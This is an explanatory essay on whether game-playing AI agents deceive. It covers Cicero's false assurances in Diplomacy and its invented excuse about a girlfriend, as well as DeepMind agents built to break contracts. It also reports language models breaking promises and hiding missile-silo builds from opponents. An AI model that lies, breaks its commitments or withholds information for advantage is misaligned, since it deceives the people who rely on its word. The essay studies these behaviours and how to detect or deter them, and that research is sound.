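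Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. Meta had not told them that one of their opponents was a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, more than double its opponents' 12.4 per cent, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but no message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero as a program.

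The designers had a strategic reason to make the agent honest. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, lying helps casual players, but strong players are honest more often because lasting alliances let them plan further ahead.

Agents can also signal without words in Diplomacy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, an agent for the silent version of the game, used moves with no tactical purpose to signal an intention to cooperate. The agent gives up something useful the unit could have done instead, so it sacrifices more by making such a move than by sending a message.

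### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Cicero can tell another player its true plan and then change that plan before it moves. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* reports that Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, said all its messages match its current plans but "sometimes it changes its mind". It had many opportunities to do so. Cicero exchanged an average of 292 messages a game over at most 16 rounds of negotiation, so it recalculated its plan at least 18 times a round on average.

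A promise does little to hold the planner to its earlier choice. The planner selects the move

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\big[u(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)\big]$$

Here *u*(*a*) is the result Cicero expects from the move *a*, and τ(*a*) is the probability that a model trained to imitate people gives that move after such a conversation. The weight λ is only 0.003. Suppose Cicero has promised peace, and the imitating model gives the peaceful move a probability of 50 per cent and an attack 1 per cent. The difference in probability then favors the peaceful move by 0.003 × log 50, or about 0.012. If *u* is measured as a share of the final score, Cicero will attack when it expects to gain more than 1.2 percentage points.

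Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero was an expert liar. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero reported back to Germany. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the attack before it made the promise. In another example, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

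The order of events rules out the possibility that Cicero promised in good faith and changed its plan later. But the promise may have fallen outside the link that Cicero's designers built between its messages and its planned moves. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people supplied the intended moves for later turns. The promise to help England if somebody invaded may therefore have reflected how human players talk to a neighbour. The girlfriend story had nothing to do with moves, so the link didn't cover it, and it most likely came from imitation too.

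Nobody rewarded the language model for misleading people, so these false statements look more like errors than like deception that persists because it is rewarded. The filter in step 4 complicates this interpretation because it estimates how each candidate message would change the other players' moves and discards messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. It would discard a warning to a player Cicero is about to attack, but it could keep a false reassurance if the filter for contradictions missed it.

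At least when Cicero stayed silent, then, it did so because silence benefited it. *AI Finds A Way* confirms that Cicero sometimes withheld messages or left out information when an honest answer would have put it at a disadvantage.

Cicero can also mislead another player by honestly changing its plan and not saying so. A driver who gives up a lane change can show everyone by switching off the indicator, but a promise in Diplomacy stands until the player who made it withdraws it. The filter discourages Cicero from withdrawing a promise when the other player's mistaken belief is useful. The player who trusted the promise then loses as much as if it had been a lie from the start.

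Park and colleagues chose striking examples and didn't count how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) counted this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 new games with 69 human players who knew they were also facing a program. Before each round of negotiation, the people entered the moves they planned to make. They also marked which of the messages they sent were lies and which of the messages they received they believed to be lies.

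A program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders. It counted persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move they hadn't planned.

| Sender and receiver | Share of messages flagged as broken commitments | Share of persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
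| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

By this count, Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. But only about half of the messages the program flagged were broken commitments, and it missed about three in ten of the real ones. The comparison is fair only if the program made these errors equally often on people's messages and Cicero's.

The count includes unannounced changes of plan, because Wongkamjan and colleagues reason that these also mislead the listener. Human players labeled which of their own messages were deliberate lies, but Cicero couldn't label its messages. The researchers did log Cicero's intents and used them to measure persuasion. Comparing each of Cicero's promises with its intent at the time and with its final move would have shown how many of its broken promises were false from the start.

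People nevertheless believed that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. They also lied in about 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2.0 per cent of their messages to one another. A sender can evidently be more truthful than the other players and still seem less trustworthy, which matters for signals that depend on trust.

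Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said that Cicero's talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing" (USC Viterbi, *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, 2024). This is hard to reconcile with so few broken commitments, unless much of the talk contained no commitment that the program could check. To train the program, the team annotated messages from human games, and about half of those messages didn't refer to any move.

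Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but this doesn't show that honesty helped it win. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the researchers let some copies talk freely, limited others to messages about moves, gave others random messages from old games, and silenced the rest. The best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. If talk hardly affects who wins, honest talk can't be the reason Cicero won.

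### Agreements, deviators and sanctions

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a DeepMind study, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) replaced conversation with formal contracts, so it was clear whether an agent had broken its word. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other in the next turn. In the other, they could agree on exactly what each of their units would do.

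The researchers started with agents that already played the silent game well and did not train them further. They added a procedure that simulated the next turn under possible contracts and searched for deals that benefited both sides. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won more often than silent ones, up to 2.49 times as often using exact contracts and up to 56 per cent more often using peace contracts.

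The researchers then made contracts non-binding and introduced agents, called deviators, that broke them. A simple deviator accepted contracts and chose its moves as if the contracts didn't exist. A conditional deviator accepted a contract, assumed that its partner would keep it, and looked for the best reply, whether or not the contract allowed it. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

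The conditional deviator is similar to Cicero, which also recalculates its best move after an agreement, using predictions that take the conversation into account. The main differences are that Cicero's messages reflect its plan at the time and that it slightly prefers moves people would make. An agent that reconsiders every promise as soon as the other side relies on it can do as much damage as one that planned to lie.

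Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others, called sanctioning agents, chose moves that maximised their own estimated chance of winning minus the deviator's. Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the deviators' advantage or reversed it. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents did.

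Finally, the researchers tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents by adjusting how much it must gain from a breach and how weak the others must be before it risks one. The best version kept 99.7 to 99.8 per cent of its contracts and won only 1.0 to 1.7 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents. When it broke a contract, it waited on average until turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts, or turn 93 of 110 with exact contracts. It went on to win just over half of those games.

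Suppose that breaking a contract gains an agent 3 points at once and that retaliation takes away half a point in each remaining turn. The agent then comes out ahead only if fewer than six turns are left. Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

Punishment can make agents almost completely honest even when they have no preference for honesty. But the punishers weigh a deviator's losses against their own chances, and may do better by leaving the punishment to others. The researchers found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to stable, and that learning agents might gradually stop punishing or start to deviate. Both defences also depend on recognising the offender for the rest of the game, whereas a driver misled by a false turn signal will probably never meet that car again.

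### Language models' promises and their moves

General-purpose language models can play Diplomacy without a planner or any special training, so only their own writing and reasoning connect their messages to their moves. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had models play France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. For eight games per model, one copy of GPT-4o found the promises in France's messages, and another checked them against France's next orders. The table shows what share of each kind of promise the models broke.

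| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, the rates ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2. These are shares of promises, whereas Wongkamjan and colleagues counted broken commitments as a share of all messages, so the rates can't be compared directly with Cicero's.

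If relying on a promise gains a player 2 when it is kept and loses them 4 when it is broken, a neighbour would gain 1.4 on average by relying on Gemini's promise to stay neutral and lose 1.9 by relying on its promise of support. All four models kept their promises of neutrality often enough for a neighbour to gain on average by relying on them, but none did so for promises of attack or support. A listener can therefore judge a promise better by its kind than by the model's overall record.

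Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Another possible explanation is that support orders are difficult to write correctly. The game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and the researchers say support orders were often invalid. A model that promises support and then writes an invalid order has made an error, but this method counts it as a betrayal.

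The method doesn't distinguish lies from changed plans, because it compares promises only with the orders that followed. Comparing them with the private diary each model kept of its strategy could have helped. The judgements are also somewhat uncertain, because different runs of the judge agreed 84 per cent of the time in a check on 50 messages.

The models broke promises even though they had received no reward for winning these games and the standard prompts gave minimal instructions. In a separate test, all the other players treated Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Mistral Small was the only model used for the other players, but training that rewarded Turkey for success against it would probably make lying more common.

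Talk may also have restrained one of the strongest players. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when neither could send messages, but by only 0.65 when both could, a lead small enough to be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies.

*Age of LLM* (2026) compares messages with actions more closely in time. Two models fight each other in a strategy game with limited vision, and the study matches each message to what its sender did in the same half-turn, which leaves the sender almost no time to change plans. Models announced that they were building missile silos much less often than they announced other routine actions, and sometimes chatted about the economy while building one. They openly announced 48 per cent of launches.

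The prompts contained only the rules and didn't ask the models to conceal anything. Still, leaving out a silo hides information without stating anything false, as the robots did when they stopped lighting up near food. About 28 per cent of losing models' final messages also contained threats or boasts, which the study calls bluffs. A losing player may mean its threats, so these messages are weaker evidence of lying than a promise that the player's next order contradicts.

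In both studies, the models met as rivals in a single match. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) had them exchange short messages before each round of a repeated game, without telling them when it would end. According to its title, the messages made their interactions more stable. The instructions told models that their counterparts might not follow through, and that both sides were expected to use messages to raise their own scores. This encourages manipulation, so any dishonesty in the messages could come from the prompt as much as from the models. Stability isn't evidence of honesty, since two players who always distrust each other can also behave consistently.

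Listeners could protect themselves by checking whether a promise is plausible before they rely on it. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's predictions to do this in Diplomacy. If a player proposes moves that differ from those Cicero expects, the proposal may be deceptive, and a warning prompts the listener to reconsider. This catches promises that the sender has little reason to keep when making them, but not promises that are in the sender's interest when made and stop being so after the next conversation.
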